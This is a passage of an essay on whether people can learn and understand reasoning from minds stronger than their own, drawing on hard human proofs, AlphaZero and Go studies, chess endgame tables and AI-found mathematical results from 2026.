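Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture went through the early part of this process within living memory. Any loop of string on the surface of a ball can be shrunk to a point without leaving the surface, but a loop through the hole of a doughnut gets stuck. Henri Poincaré asked in 1904 whether the three-dimensional counterpart of the ball's surface, called the three-dimensional sphere, is the only finite three-dimensional space without an edge in which every loop shrinks. Perelman used a method, introduced by Richard Hamilton, that evens out the curvature of a space much as heat evens out in a metal bar. Thin necks can form and pinch along the way. Perelman showed how to cut the necks and continue, and that a space in which all loops shrink disappears after finitely many cuts. Working backwards from there shows that the original space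 was the three-dimensional sphere.

Perelman posted three papers between November 2002 and July 2003, of 39, 22 and 7 pages. He also toured American universities in the spring of 2003, lecturing and answering questions. Three teams then wrote out the details. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott's notes came to about 270 pages in print, Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu's article to more than 300, and John Morgan and Gang Tian's book to more than 500. By August 2006, when Perelman declined the Fields Medal, specialists broadly agreed that the proof was right.

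So the best-prepared people in the world needed more than three years, and about four to eight pages of explanation for every page of the original. They succeeded, which is encouraging, but following a proof can take this much work even when the author is human, the papers are short and many of the readers have spent their careers on nearby problems. More than twenty years later, the whole proof is still taught mainly in graduate seminars.

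### How a first proof turns into a lesson

Perelman's papers also proved the geometrization conjecture, a much broader statement about three-dimensional spaces that Thurston had proposed. Thurston's essay, written while the full conjecture was still open, probably contains the best description of how hard mathematics becomes learnable. He argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly, which proving more theorems doesn't do by itself. He wrote that specialists in the same subfield can often explain the idea of a new proof to each other in minutes, while the same proof takes an hour in a lecture and hours or days to read as a paper.

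Explaining a proof is far harder outside its subfield, because listeners lack what William Thurston calls mental infrastructure, meaning the concepts, examples and habits of thought that an explanation takes for granted. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of one of his proofs to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour. Other parts took analysts two minutes and topologists an hour. He thought some remaining parts should take two minutes in the abstract, but nobody present could have absorbed them in less than an hour.

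Thurston's own career supplied a rough experiment. As a young man he proved dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in topology, and published them in a conventional, forbidding style. Within a few years people were leaving the field and advising students to stay out of it. He blamed the entry barrier and the shortage of credit for anyone else, not a lack of interesting questions. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he focused instead on building the infrastructure other mathematicians would need, and sent lecture notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Some readers told him that the notes were beautiful but that their seminar had spent three weeks on the details of one section. Even so, the field flourished. The comparison isn't clean, because the subjects differed and Thurston was more famous by then. But he produced both sets of ideas, so his intelligence can't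 explain why more people learned the second.

New names can also make ideas easier to teach. Thurston mentions "group", which replaced a long phrase about systems of substitutions, and says that such names make insights much easier to communicate, whether or not they gave experts any new insights. Once students can treat a group as a single thing, they have more attention left for what groups do.

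Thurston's account rests on his own experience, so it is fair to ask how far to trust it. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised him by name for leaving a proof incomplete, and *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that readers often forget he was defending himself. Jaffe and Quinn's *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* warned that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about generalising to other people's needs. Hanna and Larvor (2020), in *As Thurston Says*, object more broadly to drawing general conclusions from quotations by famous mathematicians, whose opinions about their own practice vary a great deal. The histories of calculus and Galois theory do fit Thurston's account, though, since in both, new definitions and notation came before large numbers of learners.

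Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, breaks the process into five stages: someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, someone explains it clearly, other mathematicians digest and accept it, and it enters the standard theory of the field. (Digestion here means, slightly more broadly than in Tao's usage, all the work by which a community explains, simplifies and absorbs a proof after someone has found it.) Tao calls the last stage canonicalization. A result gets its natural level of generality, its links to neighbouring results and "its right proof rather than its first proof", which is roughly what Artin's lectures did for Galois's work.

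Tao considers canonicalization the slowest and most valuable stage, and the one AI can speed up least. He expects machines to produce proofs faster than people can absorb them, and calls the result proof indigestion. On the evidence above this seems right, at least if people absorb proofs at their usual speed. It took about 140 years to get from Leibniz's first rules to Cauchy's limits. But Tao's reason is that acceptance requires slow, broad agreement among people, which is a stronger reason to doubt that a machine could make a profession accept ideas faster than to doubt that it could write a good textbook. A superintelligence that wanted to be understood could look for the right proof itself, instead of leaving people to spend a century on it.

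### A theorem that hardly anyone commands

The piece of size sixty that blocks a formula for *x*⁵ − *x* − 1 = 0 is a simple group, one that does not break down into smaller pieces. The classification of finite simple groups lists every finite one, in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. A good undergraduate can prove that the group of size sixty belongs on the list, but proving that the list is complete is much harder.

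About a hundred people wrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, in several hundred articles that total more than 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the effort, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but one case rested on a long, unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith did not close the gap until 2004, with two volumes totaling more than 1,200 pages. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began a streamlined version in the 1990s. It already fills many volumes, and mathematicians expect it to take about 5,000 pages in all. Few living people understand the whole proof well, and many of them are old.

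The classification is a serious counter-example to the idea that everything becomes teachable in time. Experts who wanted to simplify the proof and knew exactly what they were trying to explain have had decades to do it, and have so far cut its length by perhaps half or two-thirds. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, uses the classification as a precedent for AI's results, since mathematicians accept it and use it as a tool although they expect no single person to hold the whole proof in mind. Gamburd compares ordinary trust in unread results to a promissory note that anyone with the right training could redeem, but working through this proof would take such a person a good part of a career.

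An optimist can fairly answer that no single step is beyond a trained group theorist, and that the community as a whole understands the proof even if no single member does. But the community's understanding depends on its living members, so specialists have to keep learning the proof.

### A proof on which the experts are stuck

Sometimes nobody can tell whether an argument is wrong or just too hard to follow. Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University announced a proof of the abc conjecture in August 2012. The conjecture concerns whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that share no prime factor and satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. Let *d* be the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. Usually *d* is larger than *c*, but in 3 + 125 = 128 the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so *d* is only 30. The conjecture says that for any power greater than 1, even 1.0001, *c* exceeds *d* raised to that power in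 only finitely many cases.

Mochizuki's proof uses his own large theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory, and few people could get started on it. Within months, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that an argument becomes a proof only when its author can convince other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's job. In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix wrote that they had found a fatal problem in the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. Mochizuki rejected this. In 2020, a journal accepted the papers, which total 600 pages according to Yirka (2020) in *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)*. Mochizuki was the journal's editor in chief, so the acceptance persuaded few doubters.

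The most careful attempt to settle the matter is the LANA Project, which set out to write the theory in Lean. Its members include Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who had led the formalization of a theorem of Scholze's, and Yuichiro Hoshi, a colleague of Mochizuki's who knows the theory well. Before writing much code, they spent more than a year trying to understand the theory at intensive meetings in four countries. In ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), the members report that they kept getting stuck at one point. They could state the difficulty precisely enough to put it into Lean, but could not resolve it, and did not know whether the proof had a gap or they had failed to understand it. Hoshi wrote that many of them still felt an "insurmountable wall" between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12, and blamed his own explanations.

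By contrast, Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, calls the logic of the disputed part simple and blames a vicious cycle in which people won't study the theory until they trust it, but can't trust it without studying it. He says that his group has written skeletal Lean code for the last portion of the disputed step, but that this is an early part of the first of five stages. The LANA team published an interim report in July 2026, and ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) lists remaining issues among its subjects. There is still no complete Lean proof, and mathematicians generally do not accept that the conjecture has been proved.

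Of these cases, this one is most like meeting a superintelligence that explains itself badly. Able people with a patient teacher worked for over a year and still could not say whether the fault was in the argument or in themselves. If the proof is wrong, their failure to follow it was good judgement, but if it is right, most of the world's number theorists have been unable to follow a correct human argument for well over a decade. A finished Lean proof would show whether the argument is correct, but would not by itself enable them to understand it. Topaz says that having to be completely explicit also makes mathematicians rethink their concepts, which may help.

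### Who learned, and which ideas survived

Calculus is the optimists' favourite example, but fewer people learn it than they sometimes suggest. In 2024, about 280,000 American high-school students took the easier Advanced Placement calculus exam and about 148,000 took the harder one. Roughly 64 percent of the first group and 81 percent of the second scored at least 3 out of 5, the usual pass mark. That makes about 300,000 passes, equal to about 7 percent of the little over 4 million Americans in each year of that age. More students take calculus without the exam, or later at college. About one in six American high-school graduates has taken a calculus course. College surveys have typically found that at least a fifth of first-term calculus students fail, get a D or withdraw.

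These numbers could understate or overstate how many people can learn calculus. Most teenagers never try it, so the 7 percent figure is weak evidence of how many could learn it with good teaching and a reason to. The students who do try mostly chose to, so their pass rates don't show that everyone could. Students can also pass without understanding the material. Thurston complained that professors set tests much easier than the material they have "covered", and grade them on a scale that requires little understanding. He had seen students write *x*³ = 3*x*², using the equals sign to mean "has the derivative". The history is therefore much better evidence that some humans, and perhaps many, could follow superintelligent reasoning than that most could.

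This history is also subject to survivorship bias, because textbooks contain only the hard ideas that people learned to explain. The others are missing and mostly forgotten. Thurston's work on foliations shows how this can happen. He thought that by the time of his essay, few mathematicians understood anything close to the state of the art of twenty years earlier. Hardly anyone outside the field would know about this loss if he hadn't been famous enough for people to publish his regrets. Nobody has counted how many correct but difficult arguments were lost this way, so we don't know how often hard ideas become teachable, which the optimist's argument depends on. Still, Galois theory went from unreadable to routine, and that one case is enough to refute the claim that nobody will ever understand an idea that experts can't follow at first.

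The most important objection seems to be that all these ideas came from human minds. Before anyone taught calculus, a person had invented it using human memory and human pictures of moving points, and Perelman understood his own difficult proof. In each successful case, people already had evidence that a human could hold the idea, and the open question was whether others could learn it. We would have no such evidence for a superintelligence's idea. Deutsch would say that we don't need any, because any explainer can understand any explanation. He may be right, but the history of mathematics can't be evidence for his view. McGinn would expect the same history, because human mathematics would contain only ideas that humans can have.

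A fair test would use ideas chosen before anyone knew which were teachable. The ideas would have to come from machines, and no person should have understood them beforehand. They would also need to be correct, so that nobody could confuse a hard proof with a bad one, as in Mochizuki's case. A formal proof can now guarantee correctness if people read the statement carefully. Researchers could draw fifty theorems at random from the AI-generated ones that Lean has accepted, including some that nobody has yet read, and set a limit of, say, five years for teaching them.

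The learners should include specialists, ordinary graduates and people who never liked mathematics, all with as much teaching as they want from people and machines. At the end, as well as having them repeat each proof, examiners should ask them to adapt it to a new case and to say where it fails without a given assumption. The examiners would also have to count the people who gave up.

Even this test would probably favour the optimists. As Tao observes, today's models learned mathematics from theories that human mathematicians had spent centuries making clear. Their proofs may therefore be easier for people to follow than those of a machine that had worked out mathematics for itself.

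## What experts have learned from machines that outperform them

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without learning from human games. If the best players could not understand its ideas, that would be some evidence that humans could not follow superintelligent reasoning even when it is explained. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the program for ideas that human players did not seem to have, then tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters.

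### Finding ideas that people don't have

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Each layer of the network turns a position into a list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights, and that the weighted sum of these numbers is higher when the concept is present. Researchers have found many familiar concepts in networks this way, but the method would miss any idea that AlphaZero stores in a more complicated form.

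To find the weights, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with worse ones that its search had also considered. Let *z*⁺ₜ be the list of numbers after *t* moves of the chosen continuation, and *z*⁻ₜ the list after *t* moves of a worse one. They looked for weights *v* that satisfy

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step,

where the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. They also kept the total size of the weights small, which makes most of them zero. Suppose the lists had only three numbers, and went (4, 7, 2), (5, 8, 1) in the chosen continuation and (6, 3, 2), (5, 4, 3) in the worse one. Putting all the weight on the second number works, because 7 is more than 3 and 8 is more than 4. That number might measure something like control of an important square, and the plan would then have been to increase it. The real lists had as many as 16,384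 numbers. To favour advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves.

Schut and colleagues then filtered the candidates twice. For the first filter, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the finished one about positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested whether it could apply what it had learned to others. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. To filter for novelty, they tried to rebuild each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games, and kept only the concepts that AlphaZero's games always matched better. This removed 27.1 percent of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

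Novelty in this sense is a matter of statistics. A concept could pass because grandmasters rarely reach the positions where it matters, and they might recognise it at once if somebody described it. There is other evidence, though, that strong chess programs come to use ideas of their own. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. From its early layers, they could detect familiar concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but from the deeper layers the figure fell to between 50 and 65 percent. (A network may also just discard information that it no longer needs for choosing a move.)

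### What the grandmasters learned

All four grandmasters held or had held a world championship title. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw how AlphaZero would have continued in the same positions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named the concepts or explained them in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
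|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 percent to 47 percent. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, tempting Black to drive it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly pointless detour leaves Black's king weaker because the pawn has moved. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, White would be losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, and called one of the ideas "not natural".

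The study is very small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least about 0.3 if each concept counts as one measurement. The gain is still probably more than luck, but no comparison group tried the second set of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The grandmasters may also have learned only that the answers tended to be strange, and looked harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it is less likely for grandmasters, who look for unobvious moves all the time, than for weaker players.

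The first filter also affects what the result shows. Many of the 97.6 percent of candidates it discarded were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, so the figure is not the share of AlphaZero's ideas that are beyond people. The filter used a younger AlphaZero as the pupil, so nobody selected the concepts for being easy for humans. But any ideas that even this pupil could not learn from examples never reached the grandmasters, and a pessimist would most want to see those tested. The experiment supports the claim that people can learn *some* of what a stronger mind has found for itself, but gives little evidence of how much.

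It is also unclear how well the grandmasters understood what they had learned. They could apply it to new positions, which requires more than verifying a move. But neither they nor the researchers could say exactly what made the positions examples of the same concept, and the researchers warn that their descriptions may oversimplify.

### Go professionals before and after AlphaGo

Far more evidence comes from Go, a game in which players place stones on a board to surround territory. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and by the end of 2017 other superhuman programs had appeared. Professionals could study with such programs, but nobody designed a course for them. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined whether professionals played better afterwards. They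 used more than 5.8 million moves, all from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021.

For every move a player made, a superhuman program called KataGo found the move it rated best, then estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the player's own. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If the best move gave a 56 percent chance of winning and the player's move gave 53 percent, the score would be 97.

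Scores changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in their games. Shin and colleagues call a move novel if it is the first in its game to create a sequence not found in any earlier recorded game. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points and novel moves by about 1.1, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Novel moves scored about 0.6 points below other moves before the programs arrived and about 0.1 below them afterwards. These amounts are small for a single move, but they add up over the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60.

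Shin and colleagues found evidence that the professionals had done more than memorise the programs' moves. When they dropped the roughly 40 percent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest still showed the improvement. So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 about 99 percent of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before. Players' replies also improved immediately after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred moves, when a memorised sequence would not have helped. Finally, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games that an AI program had played against itself, and dated them just before the superhuman programs appeared. If players had been copying such games, fewer of their moves would now have counted as novel, but the trend in novelty hardly changed.

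These tests make it very unlikely that players were only repeating whole memorized sequences, but they are weaker evidence against memorized fragments. A corner of a Go board can look familiar even when the whole board is new, and a player might remember a program's second choice, which the study would count as a departure from KataGo's choice. Still, the player would have to judge which fragment suited the position. The study also can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, though the timing makes it hard to think of a better explanation.

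Go programs can show which move they rate highest and how much worse another would be, but not why. The professionals had to find the reasons themselves by trying alternatives and seeing how the program responded. A superintelligence that could discuss its moves would presumably be a better teacher. But the professionals have not caught up with the programs, and nothing in the study suggests that they will.

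### Perfect moves without reasons

Pessimists can find a better example in chess endgames. For positions with only a few pieces left, computers have produced complete tables that give the result of perfect play. Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, describes how the programmer Ken Thompson made one in the early 1980s for king and queen against king and rook:

1. The computer lists all 1.9 million legal positions and marks with a 0 those in which Black is already in checkmate.
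2. It marks with a 1 the positions in which White can move to a 0.
3. It marks with a 2 the positions in which Black has to move and every legal move leads to a 1.
4. It continues in this way until it can mark no more positions. The ones left over are not wins for White.

The longest win in that table takes 31 moves. According to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022), the longest forced mate takes 262 moves with six pieces on the board and 549 with seven, and the longest known solution with eight pieces and no pawns takes 584. In the six-piece record, a king, rook and knight play against a king and two knights, an ending experts used to think was normally a draw. In one computer solution of this ending, neither side captures a piece until move 243, and grandmasters can't see the purpose of most of the earlier moves. Friedel calls play of this kind "completely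 incomprehensible".

First impressions have been wrong before, though. When Thompson's table was new, strong players said winning with the queen was easy, and then failed. Walter Browne, a former United States champion, could not do it in 50 moves. World champions Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov failed too, in a hurried attempt after a tournament round. Friedel later gave the task to Peter Leko, a 14-year-old guest in his house, who also failed at first. Leko thought about it overnight, said at breakfast that he had found the method, and beat the computer with flawless play. In the 1990s the English grandmaster John Nunn wrote three books that turned many of the five-piece tables into advice players could use.

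No one has done the same for the 262-move win. The table gives a result for each position but no reasons. A person can fully understand the four steps above, and check any entry against the entries for positions one move away, yet have no idea why a particular king move is the only one that wins. Because the win has never been explained, it isn't quite an example of reasoning that people can't follow even after a good explanation.

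Minds stronger than ours may also fail to understand some chess endings. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes an eight-piece position that Black wins, but that a chess engine running at full speed without the eight-piece table rates as only slightly better for Black. Engines are far stronger than any grandmaster, so the difficulty is not limited to human brains. The long endings may have no pattern that anyone could put into a few rules, and the table may be the only full account of them. The online chess server Lichess now offers tables for a large part of the eight-piece positions that come up in practice, and they take up 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes), according to Lichess' *Op1*.

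If a superintelligence based some of its advice on enormous calculations of this sort, it would have no short reasons to give.

### The unit distance conjecture

A mathematical proof includes the reasons for its conclusion. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about points in the plane. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains nine mathematicians' own version of the proof, with comments from each of them.

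Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. If the points have whole-number coordinates, each point well inside the grid has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5: four along the grid lines, and eight that are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes these distances 1. Larger grids allow more neighbours (at a distance of √325 there are 24), but the number grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any exponent above 1, even 1.001, every large enough set has fewer pairs than *n* raised to that exponent.

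The model showed that, for arbitrarily large *n*, some sets of *n* points have at least about *n*ᶜ pairs one unit apart, where *c* is a fixed exponent above 1. Roughly, its construction generalizes a grid whose points are complex numbers *a* + *bi*, with *a* and *b* whole. The number (3 + 4*i*)/5 has size 1, so adding it to a point moves the point by exactly one unit. The construction replaces these complex numbers with richer number systems, which also contain roots such as √5. Exchanging a root for its partner, such as √5 for −√5, turns each number into several related ones, and the construction keeps only numbers whose relatives all stay below a fixed size. If each number has *f* relatives, counting itself, this leaves at most *A*ᶠ points and at least about *B*ᶠ pairs one unit apart. With the right number systems, *B* stays larger than *A* as *f* grows. If *A* were 10 and *B* were 11,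 *n* points would have at least about *n*^1.04 such pairs. In Alon and colleagues' version, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture.

Experts followed all this quickly. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the number theory involved, and he writes that it did not take him long to convince himself it was correct. He spent much of the following weekend on possible improvements. The published proof is about four pages long, and Victor Wang says that a reader needs a first or second graduate course in algebraic number theory. The mathematicians seem to have produced their version within a few weeks of the model's proof. The model had produced the mathematics in one attempt, but the experts had some help following it because people at OpenAI then worked with another AI system to improve the writing.

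The mathematicians also added a good deal, and their additions show that they understood the proof and had not just verified it. The model's proof controlled the behaviour of many different prime numbers in its number systems. After reading it, Will Sawin noticed that a single prime would do, and the joint paper calls the model's version of this step "unnecessarily subtle". The mathematicians generalised part of the argument and connected it to earlier work that the model's paper had not cited properly. Sawin then tried the method on two related problems, one about the number of *different* distances and one about points in three dimensions, and explained why it runs into serious trouble with both.

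Sawin also explains why people had missed the idea. The obvious way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one richer number system and take more and more points from it. That gives essentially the same bound for every system, so there is no sign that moving through an endless sequence of systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of making the systems larger, but found that "very scary". Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if the same experts had spent as long looking for a counterexample as they did studying the model's, they would have found one. Nobody can test that now, and Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

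Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure how far the experts were from the proof. They would be given hints, coded as briefly as possible, until they could work out the rest. If the hints take *k* bits and the experts then need time *t*, the difficulty is something like 2ᵏ + *t*, because without the hints they could have tried all 2ᵏ possibilities. "Look for a counterexample" might take one bit, though it was worth more than that here because almost everybody believed the conjecture. A later hint might be to try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers acknowledges that he is speculating, but he guesses that the whole list would be fairly short, and shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof, which nearly settled the distinct distances problem.

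If he is right, it's not surprising that the experts could follow the disproof, because they already knew nearly everything in it. A proof that needed a long list of hints might still be teachable, since a teacher can supply them all. But it would take longer to learn, and the unit distance proof doesn't show how much longer.

### Three more results

By July 2026 an AI model had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point to another. For example, one map in two dimensions sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). A map's Jacobian determinant, calculated from the derivatives of its formulas, measures how much the map stretches area or volume near each point. In this example it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere,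 another polynomial map undoes the first. Here, the second map does so by sending (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*). One can check a counterexample by calculating its determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place.

Terence Tao explained the new map the same month in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. He noted that people can verify it extremely quickly, but that a blind search would have been very unlikely to find it. Cole's factors were also hard to find and easy to check. Anyone who can differentiate polynomials could confirm the result without Tao's help, but he added an explanation of the example that people could learn from.

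The next result came from computer science. A simple method for checking whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero takes about *n*² steps, and many researchers assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. They assumed the same about the exponent 3 for finding the shortest routes between every pair of points in a network. An internal model at Anthropic proved both assumptions false, and in October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a version of the proof that they had simplified and strengthened. The exponents drop to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The practical gain is negligible, since the first of these would save less than 2 percent of the steps for a list of a billion numbers, even if the new method added no overhead. But Alman and Vassilevska Williams could not have strengthened the result if they had only checked the proof line by line.

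On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude on the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which are well-behaved rules for turning one infinite sequence into another, in a space of sequences whose squares have a finite sum. One operator puts a zero in front of a sequence and moves everything else along one place. It turns any sequence that starts with zero into another that starts with zero, so these sequences form a smaller space that the operator never leaves. For decades nobody knew whether every operator has a smaller space like this, until Claude constructed an operator that has none. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version, but other mathematicians have had hardly any time to explain or simplify it.

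A five-page proof is short even by human standards. In the 1980s the Swedish mathematician Per Enflo published a similar counterexample for a wider class of spaces. His paper was about 100 pages long and took six years to publish after he submitted it, partly because it was so hard to check. A machine's proof need not be harder to follow than a human's, and a machine that can find shorter arguments than people might sometimes be easier to learn from.

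### Which results came first

The four results produced a set of points, a polynomial map, a faster method and an operator. No one has reported that any of them required a new theory, and experts say the unit distance result did not. Gowers was relieved to hear that the model had disproved the conjecture, because he thought a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. Thomas Bloom gives a "moderated yes" to the question of whether the disproof has taught people anything about the geometry of points. It showed that number theory matters more than they had thought, but it brought no powerful new geometric tools.

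One explanation for these successes is that people can quickly absorb most of what a stronger mathematician finds. Another is that machines first solved the problems with short, easily understood answers. Litt's comments favour the second. He says that few well-known problems have been solved by a short, clever argument, and that in his own field, algebraic geometry, they usually need new theory. He adds that the best mathematics AI systems had produced on their own came from working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. That procedure would find the problems with short answers early, regardless of how much humans can understand.

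Attention also affects which proofs people digest. Wang writes that checking the unit distance proof went fairly smoothly because it was only a few pages long, and that the participants might have been less willing to work through the details of a longer one. Nine leading mathematicians worked on that result. At that rate, the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October would have required about 6,500 such contributions. Other AI proofs from 2026, including those about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis, passed a computer's checks before anyone had explained them.

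There is less reason to suspect that the chess and Go studies covered only the easy cases that came first, because AlphaZero's ideas were already far beyond human play when grandmasters encountered them. But the value of a good chess idea becomes clear within a few dozen moves, and a grandmaster can absorb it from a handful of examples, whereas people might have to study a new branch of mathematics for years before it explained anything. Gowers expects AI systems to soon solve many problems that nobody will be able to dismiss in hindsight as easier than they looked. How long specialists take to digest those solutions will be better evidence of what humans can understand than anything from the first half of 2026.

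## Proofs that were verified before anyone understood them

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Part of their proof was a computer calculation far too long for a person to check by hand. Mathematicians had never had to rely on such a calculation to accept a famous theorem, and they began to argue about what they lose when a computer does the checking.

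### Three computer proofs that people planned

Appel and Haken's plan is easy to follow. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would have the fewest countries. That map could not contain a country with only three neighbours, because one could shrink that country to a point, colour the smaller map with four colours, and then restore the country in a colour its neighbours don't use. Appel and Haken drew up a list of nearly two thousand more complicated arrangements of countries. They showed that the smallest five-colour map would have to contain at least one of them, then used a computer to show that it could contain none, so no map needs five colours.

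A reader can see why this plan would prove the theorem, but has to trust the computer about the individual arrangements. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that nobody could survey the proof, meaning read it through and check it. He imagined a Martian genius called Simon, who at first publishes ordinary proofs but later only reports that he has verified proofs too long to print. Other Martians can reconstruct only some of these results, but accept them all because "Simon says". Tymoczko thought people had better grounds for trusting a computer than the Martians had for trusting Simon, but he also thought mathematics would now rest partly on experiment.

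A superintelligence that announced theorems without proofs would be in Simon's position. If it supplied formal proofs, it would avoid that position, but people still might not see why the theorems hold. Gamburd quotes a 1978 lecture in which Haken distinguished a proof, a finite series of elementary steps, from the demonstration a person reads. Haken said the computer could print all the steps, perhaps on 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" That was a fair question for the four-colour theorem, since nearly everyone thought the computer's part was tedious and not deep. A simpler 1997 proof has only 633 arrangements, but it still needs a computer.

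Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, announced in 1998, followed the same pattern. Johannes Kepler had guessed that no packing of equal spheres fills more than about 74 percent of space, the density of a greengrocer's stack of oranges. Hales reduced the problem to several thousand patterns of spheres around a central sphere, and used a computer to show that none of them gives a denser packing. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99 percent certain of the proof but could not check all the computer's calculations. In response, Hales organised a formal proof, which his team finished in 2014. It removed the remaining doubt but added little to people's understanding, because Hales had designed the strategy himself and could already explain it.

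Peter Scholze reported that he learned what makes one of his own proofs work only through having it formally verified. He and Dustin Clausen had proved a theorem in a new theory that joins analysis to algebra. Scholze had spent much of 2019 on the proof, and thought that probably nobody else had dared to go through the details. In December 2020 he asked for help in verifying it, and a team led by Johan Commelin checked the hardest part in about six months. When he asked for help, Scholze had not understood why the argument needed to leave the real numbers for a more complicated system of series. The team had to write out a good deal of geometry about convex shapes, which have no dents, and this made him see that leaving the real numbers turns a non-convex problem into a convex one.

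Scholze, a leading mathematician, had written a correct proof without knowing why one of its main steps was necessary. Gamburd claims that for three centuries, apart from a few contested cases, mathematicians understood everything they certified. Scholze's experience suggests that this is too simple, as does the long period in which people used calculus without a good account of it. But Scholze came to understand the step because people wrote the formal proof slowly, by hand, and asked him questions as they went. Nobody has to do that when an AI system writes the code, so his experience is not a reason to expect that formal proofs will generally bring understanding.

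### A proof that nobody had read, and one that took half an hour to explain

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. It can, at least if an outside force pushes it in the right way. According to Gamburd, some ten thousand AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours, as a text of 166 pages and 616,000 lines of Lean. When Gamburd wrote about it soon afterwards, nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole text.

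The machine built on several years of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had constructed solutions of this kind with pencil and paper for the simpler equations of an ideal fluid. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of the Courant Institute took this work much further with the help of AI and Lean. Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Terence Tao in a half-hour telephone call.

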